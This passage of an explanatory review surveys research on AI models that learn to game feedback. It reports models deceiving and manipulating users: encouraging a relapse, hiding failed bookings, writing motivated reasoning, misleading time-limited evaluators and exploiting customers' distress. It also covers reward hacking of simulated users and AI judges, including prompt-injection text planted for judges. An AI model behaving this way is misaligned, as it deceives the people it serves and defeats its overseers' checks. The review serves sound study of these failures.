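Carroll compares the situation to a game of whack-a-mole. The incentive to influence the user remains after each correction, so the behaviour comes back in a form that the latest detector misses. The booking results fit this description well, though they show only one such step. A better filter might have caught the discouragement too, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model would then have found another way around it.

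### Tests that missed the change

Companies normally test a new model before releasing it. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user hints at another answer. The other checks whether its comments on an argument, a maths solution or a poem become more positive when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The toxicity test has the model complete sentences and scores the results for offensive language.

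The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on the tests. The model trained on therapy conversations in which 2% of users were gameable scored the same as the original. Mixing in safety data improved the test scores without removing much of the harm, so a developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

The tests probably missed the harmful behaviour because they contained nothing like a dependent user in a therapy app or a tool that had just failed. The other results don't fit the explanation that the models had learned something too narrow to show up elsewhere. Harmful behaviour carried over easily to subjects that the researchers had held back from training, and sometimes to entirely different settings. For instance, a model trained only on action advice consistently lied about failed bookings.

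The researchers recommend examining conversations like those used in training, because any trigger the model has learned will occur there. Usually only the developer can do this. A language model used as a judge could identify the open encouragement in therapy talk, but was much less reliable on the subtler steering in booking and action advice, where the filters also failed.

### Reasons written to fit the behaviour

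Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer might hope to find signs of manipulation there. Williams and colleagues trained a model on therapy conversations in which 10% of the users were gameable, without using written reasoning. After training, they asked the model to plan its answers on a private "scratchpad".

The model received two profiles of the same man, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was tempted to use it to get through a week of work. Only his character traits differed. When the profile described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model reasoned that he needed the drug to keep his job and that validating his beliefs would keep him coming back, and it encouraged him to relapse. When the profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model reasoned about the dangers and urged him not to relapse.

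The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. To make this as hard as possible, the researchers wrote a profile stating that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took the drug. The model advised against taking it in one of 20 answers. In some of the others it dismissed the doctors, and in at least one it misread the profile and reasoned that he would die without the drug. When the researchers asked whether recommending drug use could ever be excusable, the same model said it never could.

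Williams and colleagues call this *motivated reasoning*, after the human habit of finding arguments for a conclusion one already favours. The scratchpad isn't a reliable account of the model's motives, because written reasoning can differ from whatever produced the answer. The instructions also told the model to keep asking itself why it wanted what it wanted, and the researchers chose them because milder instructions produced only vague answers. In the booking task, the scratchpad changed the model's behaviour. The model stopped inventing confirmations but still didn't mention the error, and in one plan it described mentioning it as "not helpful."

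Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used the same basic training method with written reasoning switched on throughout. They rewarded Llama 3 8B for particular choices, then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training progressed, the model followed the principles less and wrote more elaborate justifications for breaking them. A small monitor model sometimes flagged a violation when it saw only the answer, but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning. The reasoning almost never misled a more capable monitor. The rewards didn't come from users who could be influenced, so the study confirms the finding about reasoning but not the one about feedback gaming.

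### How much can simulated users prove?

The main experiment's obvious weakness is that it involved no real people. Language models wrote the users' profiles, played the users and rated the answers. Williams and colleagues reply that a test with real people would have been expensive and, in settings such as drug use, possibly unethical. They also argue that their simulated users don't have to be typical. If a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers, the 2% result suggests that a model could learn to find them during training.

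They give several reasons to expect such a minority. People like to have their views confirmed, often rate an answer before they see its consequences, and don't see everything an assistant does. A few may deliberately reward bad behaviour.

This is a good reply to the objection that most people aren't like the simulated users. But it assumes that real gameable users would be as consistent as these, who all followed the same prompt and had profiles written to reveal that they were gameable. Real feedback is sparser and noisier, but a real service has far more of it in total. If one user in a thousand were gameable, a service with ten million users would have ten thousand of them.

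The same kinds of harm emerged in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, although the researchers had tuned the training less carefully for them. This makes the size of the model less of a concern. Still, all of these models are small and old by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about how a much more capable model with stronger safety training would respond. An earlier version of the experiment, which trained only on the best conversations and without KTO, gave similar results more slowly.

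The researchers expect more powerful training methods to make the manipulation more effective, since it results from the imperfect feedback rather than the algorithm. That seems right when manipulation is the best available way to get approval, as in their booking setting, but not when honest work could get more approval.

Conversations lasted only one or two turns. Theory suggests that longer horizons could favour slower kinds of influence, so the researchers also tried training over as many as ten steps. Harm didn't increase significantly over the short conversations. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence about whether longer horizons increase harm. The experiments do show that a model can learn serious manipulation from rewards that arrive almost immediately, as next-turn rewards do.

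Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment with human evaluators. They argue that paid evaluators should be harder to game than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge it. If so, evidence that training can teach a model to mislead evaluators would probably understate how well it could learn to mislead users.

### Human evaluators with a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a short program to solve a problem.

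The rewards in this study came from reward models and tests, not directly from the people who took part. For the reading questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, a program was rewarded if it passed the problem's two easiest tests. The researchers used this rule to imitate human evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

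The researchers then recruited 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions, and 10 students who could program. The evaluators had three minutes to judge an argument or ten to judge a program, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after training. They earned more when they were right. Each comparison used 250 questions.

| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
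|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy hardly changed, so the rise in approval wasn't due to better work. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

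After training, the reading model was better at defending wrong answers. Both versions invented evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. Its incorrect programs could pass all of an evaluator's own three to five tests. In one case, the trained model's program fooled its evaluator despite passing only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

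Wen and colleagues checked some simpler explanations for the rise in evaluators' errors. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so a few easily persuaded people weren't responsible. The programming evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers rewarded real correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong, which points to the flawed reward as the cause.

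They also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code under certain conditions, but on this model it was little better than guessing.

Unlike chatbot users, the evaluators had no stake in the answer, judged each question once, and wrote nothing that the model then learned from. Training used a substitute for human judgement instead of the evaluators' reactions, and the tricks the models learned for exploiting that substitute also worked on people.

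### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. Carroll also helped lead the experiment with simulated users, so one of the critics accepts that the incentive exists.

In the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage. The model in training rarely received enough of the passage either, because the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

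Chandna and colleagues first ran the original set-up with the general reward model, and reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. This time accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%.

The missing text explains only part of the original result. When the researchers cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore looks fragile, since either the newer model or the new prompts removed the decline. The researchers didn't test which one did.

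The replication covered one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluations. In the programming task, the original code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers. This might have encouraged dense programs, but nobody has shown that correcting it would remove the effect.

Wen and colleagues say the missing information was part of the design, since people with little time can't read a long passage to check every answer. The critics respond that the paper doesn't mention these choices, and that the judges in the earlier work it drew on had other help, such as verified quotations. The critics also consider the set-up unrealistic for standard training with paid raters, where a developer would want both the model and the judge to have the information they need.

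The criticism is convincing for ordinary training. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers after training, but the model usually lacked the information to answer, and the reward model couldn't check its answers without the passage. Users' replies can create much the same conditions. Someone who thanks an assistant without opening the file is rewarding work they haven't checked, as the reward model did. And an assistant whose booking tool has failed can't do what the user asked, much as the model couldn't answer the question.

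On this reading, the two experiments agree more than the dispute over them suggests. Training favoured deception when the model couldn't do the task and the judge couldn't tell. When both had the full passage, the model learned to answer correctly. The failed replication does weaken the claim that Wen and colleagues' figures are a conservative estimate of what would happen with real users, because the conditions in their study favoured deception more than ordinary rating usually does.

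### Later models and other audiences

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) extended the idea to models that compete for an audience. Two newer small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of twenty people with different biographies, who chose between competing messages, and training favoured the message that the majority preferred. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

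A separate model then checked the messages for problems such as false product claims. These problems became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell. Some of the percentage increases sound large because the starting rates were low. For example, Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%.

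With the simpler training method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its success with simulated customers improved by only 0.08 percentage points. In that case the misrepresentation looks more like a side effect of training than a way to persuade customers. El and Zou also showed pairs of sales texts to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. Only 2.6% of that model's pitches contained misrepresentations, so the preference probably had more to do with the style of the other 97%. The study shows that gains with a simulated audience can carry over to people, but it doesn't show that people preferred dishonest pitches.

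*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied targeting without any such training. It tested whether customer-service assistants would use a customer's difficulties to pursue a goal set by the company. (This is a different team from the Jiang and colleagues who formalised rewards based on replies.) In one case, an airline customer short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without a hidden goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

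Of 15 models, 14 followed such goals, and 12 used the customer's distress or financial trouble to support those goals. Among the nine open models, the rate of exploitative replies was 10.4 percentage points higher when customers mentioned financial strain than when they said money was no problem, and 6.7 points higher when they were distressed than when they were calm. But the models exploited customers who admitted to knowing little about the subject slightly less than they exploited knowledgeable ones.

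The companies' instructions caused this behaviour, so it isn't a replication of feedback gaming. However, most of these models could turn a disclosed difficulty into a sales argument after one sentence of instruction, which is relevant to how easily such answers could arise during training. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which promoted the company's choice in at most 2.1% of replies, even when the instructions offered points for success.

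## What goes wrong when a simulated user or an AI judge stands in for the person?

Developers often train against simulated users, as Williams and colleagues did, because they are cheap. A language model can play the customer in a hundred thousand practice conversations, far more than a company could ask of its real customers. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) treats this as a distinct training method, with simulated users that range from cooperative to vague and emotional.

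A language model can replace the person by writing the replies, scoring the conversation, or both. Either way, the policy can learn habits that earn reward from the stand-in and keep them when people use it. Some of these habits would have earned reward from people too, while others work only on language models and make the assistant worse for people.

### An easier customer

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with real people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, which tests how an AI agent handles airline and retail requests.

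The simulated customers were more polite and more forthcoming than real people. About 29% of people's messages were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of those from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Simulators tended to give names and order numbers at the start, while people often waited for the agent to ask. When something went wrong, people complained ("This is ridiculous"), whereas many simulators politely suggested trying something else.

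The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people but in up to 77.8% with simulators. Only the four models built specifically to imitate people or play roles made the agent do worse. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the models' difficulty following complicated role-playing instructions, not to greater realism. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

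*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap, with 63.6% success when people played the customer and 82% to 84% when three leading commercial models did. Its agent ran on GPT-5.5, but Zhou and colleagues got the same figure for people with an agent running on GPT-5.2. If *MIMESIS* reused that figure, part of its gap may come from a better agent rather than easier customers.

These differences make a simulated user easier to steer than a person. If it reacts to a phrase the same way every time, training quickly reinforces the phrase. If it is cooperative, a leading question will usually get a helpful answer. Because developers train language models to follow instructions, a simulator may obey a sentence in the assistant's message that a person would just find odd.

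Simulators also tend to rate conversations more favorably than people do. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the same questionnaire as the human customers. On short rating scales, its scores were 1.11 points higher than people's for how human-like the agent was and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use it again. It judged whether the agent had completed the task slightly more harshly than people did.

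### Learning the simulator instead of the job

A developer can make a simulated user more or less predictable by changing its *temperature*, which controls how random its choice of words is. A language model gives each possible next word a raw score $z$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i \propto \exp(z_i/T).$$

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a simulator has a 60% chance of choosing a word that leads to a helpful hint and a 40% chance of choosing one that doesn't. The odds in favor of the hint are 1.5 to 1. At a temperature of 0.1, they become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the hint comes 98% of the time. An agent that finds the question that prompts this hint can then rely on getting it.

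*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested what this does to training. In its practice tasks, a simulated user knows what the customer wants, and an agent has tools for changing a company's database. The agent earns reward for each change that brings the database closer to the correct final state and loses some for breaking a company rule. The conversation itself isn't scored, so the agent earns no reward for thanks or praise.

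The simulated user is given the goal and the agent has to find it out, so the user's replies can help the agent. Zeng and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn phrasings that draw extra hints or more helpful answers from a particular simulator, which they call *user-simulator hacking*.

The researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user. They set the user's temperature to 0.1 in one run, which made its replies more predictable, and to 1.0 in the other. The agent trained with the predictable user learned faster, earned more reward and kept its high scores when tested with DeepSeek-V3.2. But when GPT-4.1 played the user, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the more varied user earned less reward in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1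 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other agent's.

A developer who tested the first agent only with the simulator it trained with would have seen no problem. But the scores alone can't show that the agent was extracting hints. An agent trained on similar phrasing thousands of times might also get worse at handling anything else. Either explanation would produce the same curves, and either is a reason to test with a different simulator.

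The experiment also shows that rewarding results instead of reactions has limits. A database check prevents the agent from earning reward with a false "all done", but it doesn't remove the incentive to steer what the user says next.

A database check also doesn't always match the customer's view. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's database check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The researchers conclude that the check misses much of what matters to users, for instance when the agent solves the problem in an unexpected but valid way. Some customers may also have believed a false report of success, since they could learn what was in the database only from the agent.

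### Variety and realism

Zeng and colleagues recommend more diverse simulated users. They consider a higher temperature only a first step and suggest using several language models, giving the simulated users different personalities, and having those users interrupt or make mistakes.

Suh and colleagues trained assistants with two kinds of simulated user, a role-playing model and a simulator fitted to real users' messages. Giving the role-playing model real opening messages and varied personalities produced better assistants, but none as good as the one trained with the fitted simulator. Using a larger fitted simulator brought a significant gain, but using a larger role-playing model did not.

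They also swapped the simulators after training. When the basic role-playing simulator played the user, the assistant trained on it scored 88.5 out of 100 and the assistant trained on the fitted simulator scored 88.7. When the fitted simulator played the user, they scored 72.9 and 82.5 respectively. As in LOGIGEN, the weakness showed only when the simulated user changed. In a separate test on real requests, the difference between the two assistants was largest in creative writing and not significant in maths or coding, where success depends less on working with the user.

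Phan and colleagues trained a simulated user to be difficult. Its 13 habits, which they derived from real conversations, include keeping a criterion secret, changing the requirements bit by bit and refusing to clarify. They then trained some agents with this simulator as the user and others with GPT-5.5. They tested both groups on eight kinds of task, three of them new to the agents, with nine other simulators and no real people as users. The agents trained with the difficult user did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5.

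Training with varied simulators can remove tricks that work on only one, but not those that work on all of them. If no simulated customer can see the booking system, falsely confirming a booking may satisfy them all. More realistic simulators could make this problem worse, because the more closely they imitate people, including people's trust in confident reports, the more likely a deception learned in training is to work on real people.

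### Questions nobody needed

A habit learned with a simulated user can also spread to conversations where it doesn't belong. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a case from training Beam, a large model whose weights anyone can download. Reflection trained one version for technical work and another for conversation and safety, then merged them. The conversational version practised customer service and personal assistance with a simulated user. In some tasks the user held back information at first, so the model had to ask for it.

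Asking questions was helpful in those tasks, but after this training the model also asked unnecessary follow-up questions and sought unnecessary clarification in other conversations. Reflection responded by adding two AI graders to the reward for helpful conversation. One checked for superfluous content, such as follow-up questions and the model's approving remarks about its own work. The other checked for missing content, as when the model asked for clarification instead of answering, or refused without justification.

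Each grader's verdict set a factor that multiplied the original reward. If an answer would have earned 0.8 and a grader applied a factor of 0.5, it would earn 0.4. Reflection compared the graders' warnings with human labels and gave more weight to the kinds of warning that were usually right. The weighting matters because a crude penalty on questions would also suppress the ones users need. Reflection reports that the graders reduced both follow-up questions and clarifications, but doesn't say by how much.

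The company blames the practice tasks for the habit. It also says the behaviours the graders penalise are common ways of gaming the helpfulness reward, so that reward may have helped to sustain the habit. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) gives a clearer example of an AI judge encouraging needless questions. It trained a model to write realistic conversation, with a small language model as the judge. The model learned to ask unnecessary clarifying questions, write very long replies, repeat earlier messages word for word and offer several alternative replies in brackets. Filtering stopped some of the simpler tricks, but a reward based on length led to new ones. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use in training.

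The essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that simulated users could also teach the opposite habit, in which a model never returns to the user. If a practice task has no simulated user, a model that admits it is stuck can't earn reward. If developers add impossible tasks but make them all short, the model may learn to admit defeat early or not at all. And if the many companies that build practice tasks disagree about when a model should come back with a question, the safest general strategy may be to keep going, even by cheating. The essay has no direct evidence that simulated users are this inconsistent. But Beam's needless questions show that what a model learns from a simulated user in one kind of task can change how it behaves in another.

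### Text written for the judge

A model can also exploit how an AI judge interprets wording. For factual questions, Reflection at first gave Beam more reward for a confident correct answer than for a hedged one. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and Beam learned to exploit this. Reflection then switched to a simpler scale, with 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong one, and told the judge to count a hedged answer as declining. On this scale, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model has more than an even chance of being right.

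Sometimes the policy addresses the judge directly. This is a form of *prompt injection*, in which text that a model is supposed to assess acts as an instruction to it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports many such attempts by a model trained on AI judges' verdicts. Some passages falsely indicated that the material under review had ended. Others restated the user's request with extra requirements that the model's own answer met, which could make the judge mark down a competing answer.

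*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measured how often planted text gets a judge to accept it. The judges compare an answer with the known correct one, and the researchers submitted phrases that contained no answer. Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model, accepted one phrase on about seven of 471 problems (1.5%) and another on about two (0.4%). Both phrases were short and generic, and neither was an order. The judge accepted none of the other phrases, and the researchers' collection includes text posing as a system message and a ready-made verdict.

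Even a low acceptance rate can matter because training gives the policy many attempts. The researchers wanted judges for their training experiments that accepted at least one phrase about 10% of the time. They calculated that a policy that wrote such a phrase in 4% of its answers would then receive about one undeserved reward per training step, or about 300 over 300 steps. Another policy had received roughly that many when it learned to exploit a deliberately flawed judge. An acceptance rate of 1.5% would give about 45, which might be too few for the habit to take hold, but a longer training run would provide more.

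These figures may understate the risk in conversation, because a judge that is given the correct answer has an easy task. The judge in OpenClaw-RL has no correct answer, and it reads the assistant's message alongside the user's reply. A simulated user faces the same risk because it must read each message to reply. It can also lose track of its role when nobody is attacking it. Zhou and colleagues found that some simulators introduced themselves as the customer-service agent.

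An AI judge can still predict human preferences well if developers keep checking it against people. Reflection's first attempt to train conversational quality collapsed when the model exploited the reward model. The company fixed the exploits, switched to stronger judges and collected fresh human ratings every two weeks. Its automated comparison then predicted that Reflection's model, Beam, would beat a rival, GLM-5.2, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time.

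### Taking the score from the simulated user

A polite reply can hide dissatisfaction, so an outside judge has to guess at it. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, tried to avoid this guesswork by having the simulated user rate the assistant. Before each reply, the simulated user writes a private assessment that includes a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a note on whether the assistant followed the instructions. The assistant never sees these assessments, but the average rating over the conversation becomes the reward.

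The researchers trained the simulator on real conversations from WildChat. Those logs don't record what users were thinking, so Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read the conversations and supplied the assessments. The researchers then trained a small assistant with different simulated users and different sources of reward:

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|---:|
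| None (before training) | None | 28.8% |
| Model told to play a user | External AI judge | 39.8% |
| Model told to play a user | The simulator's own rating | 40.5% |
| Simulator trained to assess | External AI judge | 41.1% |
| Simulator trained to assess | The simulator's own rating | 41.4% |

With both kinds of simulated user, training on the simulator's own rating produced a slightly better assistant than training on the external judge's rating. For the simulator trained to assess, the difference was 0.36 percentage points, which is smaller than the variation between repeated tests of the same assistant. Training without a separate judge also needed less than half as much computation, which is a more convincing advantage.

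The last column, which the paper calls "satisfaction", shows how Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the assistants' answers to 1,024 requests against a list of requirements for each request. No users were asked whether they were satisfied. Gemini also wrote the assessments used to train the simulator to rate answers, so its preferences may have shaped both the reward and the test. That can't fully explain the simulator's small advantage, because the model that was only told to play a user showed a similar advantage without that training.

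The researchers compared the simulators' ratings with those of real people in 909 conversations about maths or writing. The correlation was between 0.38 and 0.40 for simulators trained to assess, and between 0.24 and 0.34 for those only told to play a user. The training helped, but a correlation of 0.4 still leaves many ways for an assistant to raise the simulator's rating without pleasing a person. Nobody has yet tested whether people prefer the resulting assistant. In the final test, the assistant also gave only one answer to each request, so the results couldn't show whether it had learned to steer the simulator over several turns.

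Phan and colleagues use a simulator's private thoughts more cautiously. Their simulator learned partly from people's reports of why they had sent a message and what they thought of the answer. During the agent's training, another model turns the simulator's thoughts and next reply into a short coaching note, which helps determine which parts of the agent's message to reinforce. The task reward stays in place. Adding the notes raised the agents' average score with the nine unfamiliar simulators from 29.5 to 31.1.

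Making the simulator's private thoughts more faithful would not fix every problem. Naous and colleagues deliberately limited their simulator's thoughts to things a real user could notice, such as a wrong format or a missing part of the answer. This makes the simulator more realistic, but if an assistant falsely reports that it has finished a booking, the simulator could rate it as highly as a customer who hasn't checked.

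## What has happened when chatbots were trained on real people's reactions?

Researchers were already training chatbots on people's replies in 2019, and companies with very large audiences have since used people's reactions to train live products. Chatbots learn different habits depending on whether they are trained to get hearts, further messages or cheerful answers. It is harder to tell whether any of these chatbots learned to steer people. A study would have to show that people reacted more favorably to messages that were no more helpful to them, and developers mostly measure only the reactions.

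### Cheerful answers

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained new chatbots on 14,232 exchanges they collected from a website where visitors could talk to more than 40 small chatbots. The reward combined several signs in the visitor's messages, including positive sentiment, the number of words typed and laughter, measured by counting each "ha". It also included a bonus when the chatbot asked a question, which did not depend on the visitor's reply.

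One version was trained with no penalty for drifting from its starting model. It earned the bonus by asking a question on every turn and making every message as long as the system allowed, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Other versions were trained with the same kind of penalty as in the booking calculation. Their English stayed plausible, and they became polite and cheerful. One of them told a user "i'm so happy that you're not alone", and the user thanked it for being nice.

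The researchers then had paid raters talk to the chatbots. The versions with the penalty drew more positive reactions than the model they started from, but the raters didn't rate the conversations any higher. A larger follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), found a wider gap between reactions and ratings. Raters gave the version that drew the warmest reactions a total of 11.3 on five seven-point scales, compared with 16.0 for the starting model.

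Some of that gap arose because the trained chatbots repeated themselves. Their worst marks relative to the starting model were for variety. The researchers suspect that with so little data, the chatbots settled on the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. But they also trained eight chatbots on one reward each, and those results are harder to attribute to a shortage of data. The chatbot rewarded for using cheerful words itself drew the warmest reactions of the eight but got the lowest total rating, 12.1. The one rewarded for not repeating itself got the highest, 15.5. The margins of error are wide, at nearly two points either way.

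This is a mild form of steering, and the studies showed it directly. People tend to answer warmth with warmth, so a chatbot can improve the mood of the replies without improving the conversation. Nobody was deceived, and the raters could still say the conversation was poor when asked, but a system that used only the replies would have missed that.

### Getting people to write again

The 2020 study also checked which signals correlated with an explicit thumbs-up. Conversation length did not, so the researchers left it out of the reward. Other developers have treated continued chatting as the main sign of success.

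In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) compared several signals. They used the same data for each: 3.1 million messages from people to Meta's public chatbot BlenderBot and 3.1 million from BlenderBot to them. For each signal, they trained a model to predict whether a message would produce it. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the model picked one. Crowd workers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's usual ones, and a language model labelled their content. In the table, the margin is the share of comparisons the chosen replies won minus the share they lost.

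| What the predictor looked for | Margin over usual replies | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing (usual replies) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any further message | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A message of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A positive message of at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| A joyful message of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that were likely to get any further message from the user made the chatbot more controversial and unfriendly, and crowd workers liked its replies no better. Pang and colleagues suggest that such replies may provoke people into answering. Choosing replies that were likely to get a joyful response halved the number of controversial replies, but the researchers warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice.

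The suggestion about provocation is an inference, because no user ever answered the selected replies. Crowd workers only read them at the end of old conversations. A control supports the inference. When the researchers used no feedback and picked the candidate that BlenderBot rated most probable, controversial and unfriendly replies became slightly rarer, so picking from 20 candidates doesn't by itself make replies more controversial or unfriendly. The same control weakens the evidence that requests for information are a way to keep people talking. Selecting for any further message raised the share of replies that asked for information from 32.5% to 47.5%, but the control alone raised it to 43%.

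*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research trained reward models on the behavior of people using its app, which lets them talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. One model predicted whether the user would send another message, which is a very direct next-turn reward. Others predicted whether the user would ask for a different answer or give a high star rating. The chatbot wrote several candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score.

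In live tests, training chatbots on people's reactions made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%. The gains grew steadily with the amount of data. A small reward model trained on 24 million examples lengthened conversations by about 50%.

Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and return more often. That is reasonable for an entertainment app, and the return visits suggest that the chatbot wasn't merely provoking arguments. But someone may also come back because a character seemed hurt when they left, and neither conversation length nor return visits can be used to distinguish that from being captivated. The chatbot may have steered users, but the published figures don't establish that it did. The company hoped to go further by repeatedly retraining both the chatbot and the reward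 model on the newest conversations.

### Hearts, and a chatbot that kept saying goodbye

Users of Meta's assistant, Meta AI, can press and hold a message to give it a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) were interested in these "love" reactions because they correlated with users coming back. When the share of first-day messages that a new user gave a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up reactions went with 5% higher odds.

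One reward model was trained on a million examples to predict whether users would give a reply a heart. It forecast well which of ten earlier versions of the assistant would get more hearts (a correlation of 0.95), but it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also tended to give appropriate refusals low scores, since people rarely give them hearts.

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Training rewarded all three for helpfulness and safety, as judged by reward models trained on expert annotators' preferences. It also gave one version a small reward for predicted hearts, and another version three times as much. Real users received the three versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each.

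| | No heart reward | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hearts from users, relative to the first version | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies that broke safety rules in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version received about 1,280 hearts per million messages, up from about 1,000. It had a more cheerful tone and used more exclamation marks. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

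The result in the last row of the table arose because people often give a heart as they leave. In the old conversations, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart. The reward model learned this association, and the assistant then started saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving. The reward model gave a high score to one reply that answered a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you." When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye, and again each time the user typed more.

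Han and colleagues call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. It is a poor example of steering, however, because the goodbyes scored well through a coincidence in the reward model's data, and there is no sign that they had much effect on people. If every additional goodbye had attracted hearts at twice the usual rate, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would have increased hearts by about 2%. The observed increase was 28%, so nearly all of it came from something else, most likely the warmer tone.

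The warmer tone is the more plausible example of steering. Real people gave more hearts to a model whose helpfulness score had fallen by 16%, which fits the definition of feedback gaming quite well. But hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where warmth is arguably part of the job and a score based on annotators' preferences may undervalue it. The live test measured the change in people's reactions. It is fair to infer from this that the assistant won them over with manner at the expense of substance, but there is no evidence that it misled anyone.

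The researchers dealt with the problem by giving hearts a smaller weight. The moderate version still said "bye" nearly three times as often as the original, but they didn't see it repeat itself. They suggest that a future version could count hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness.

### Why another Meta team kept users' reactions at arm's length

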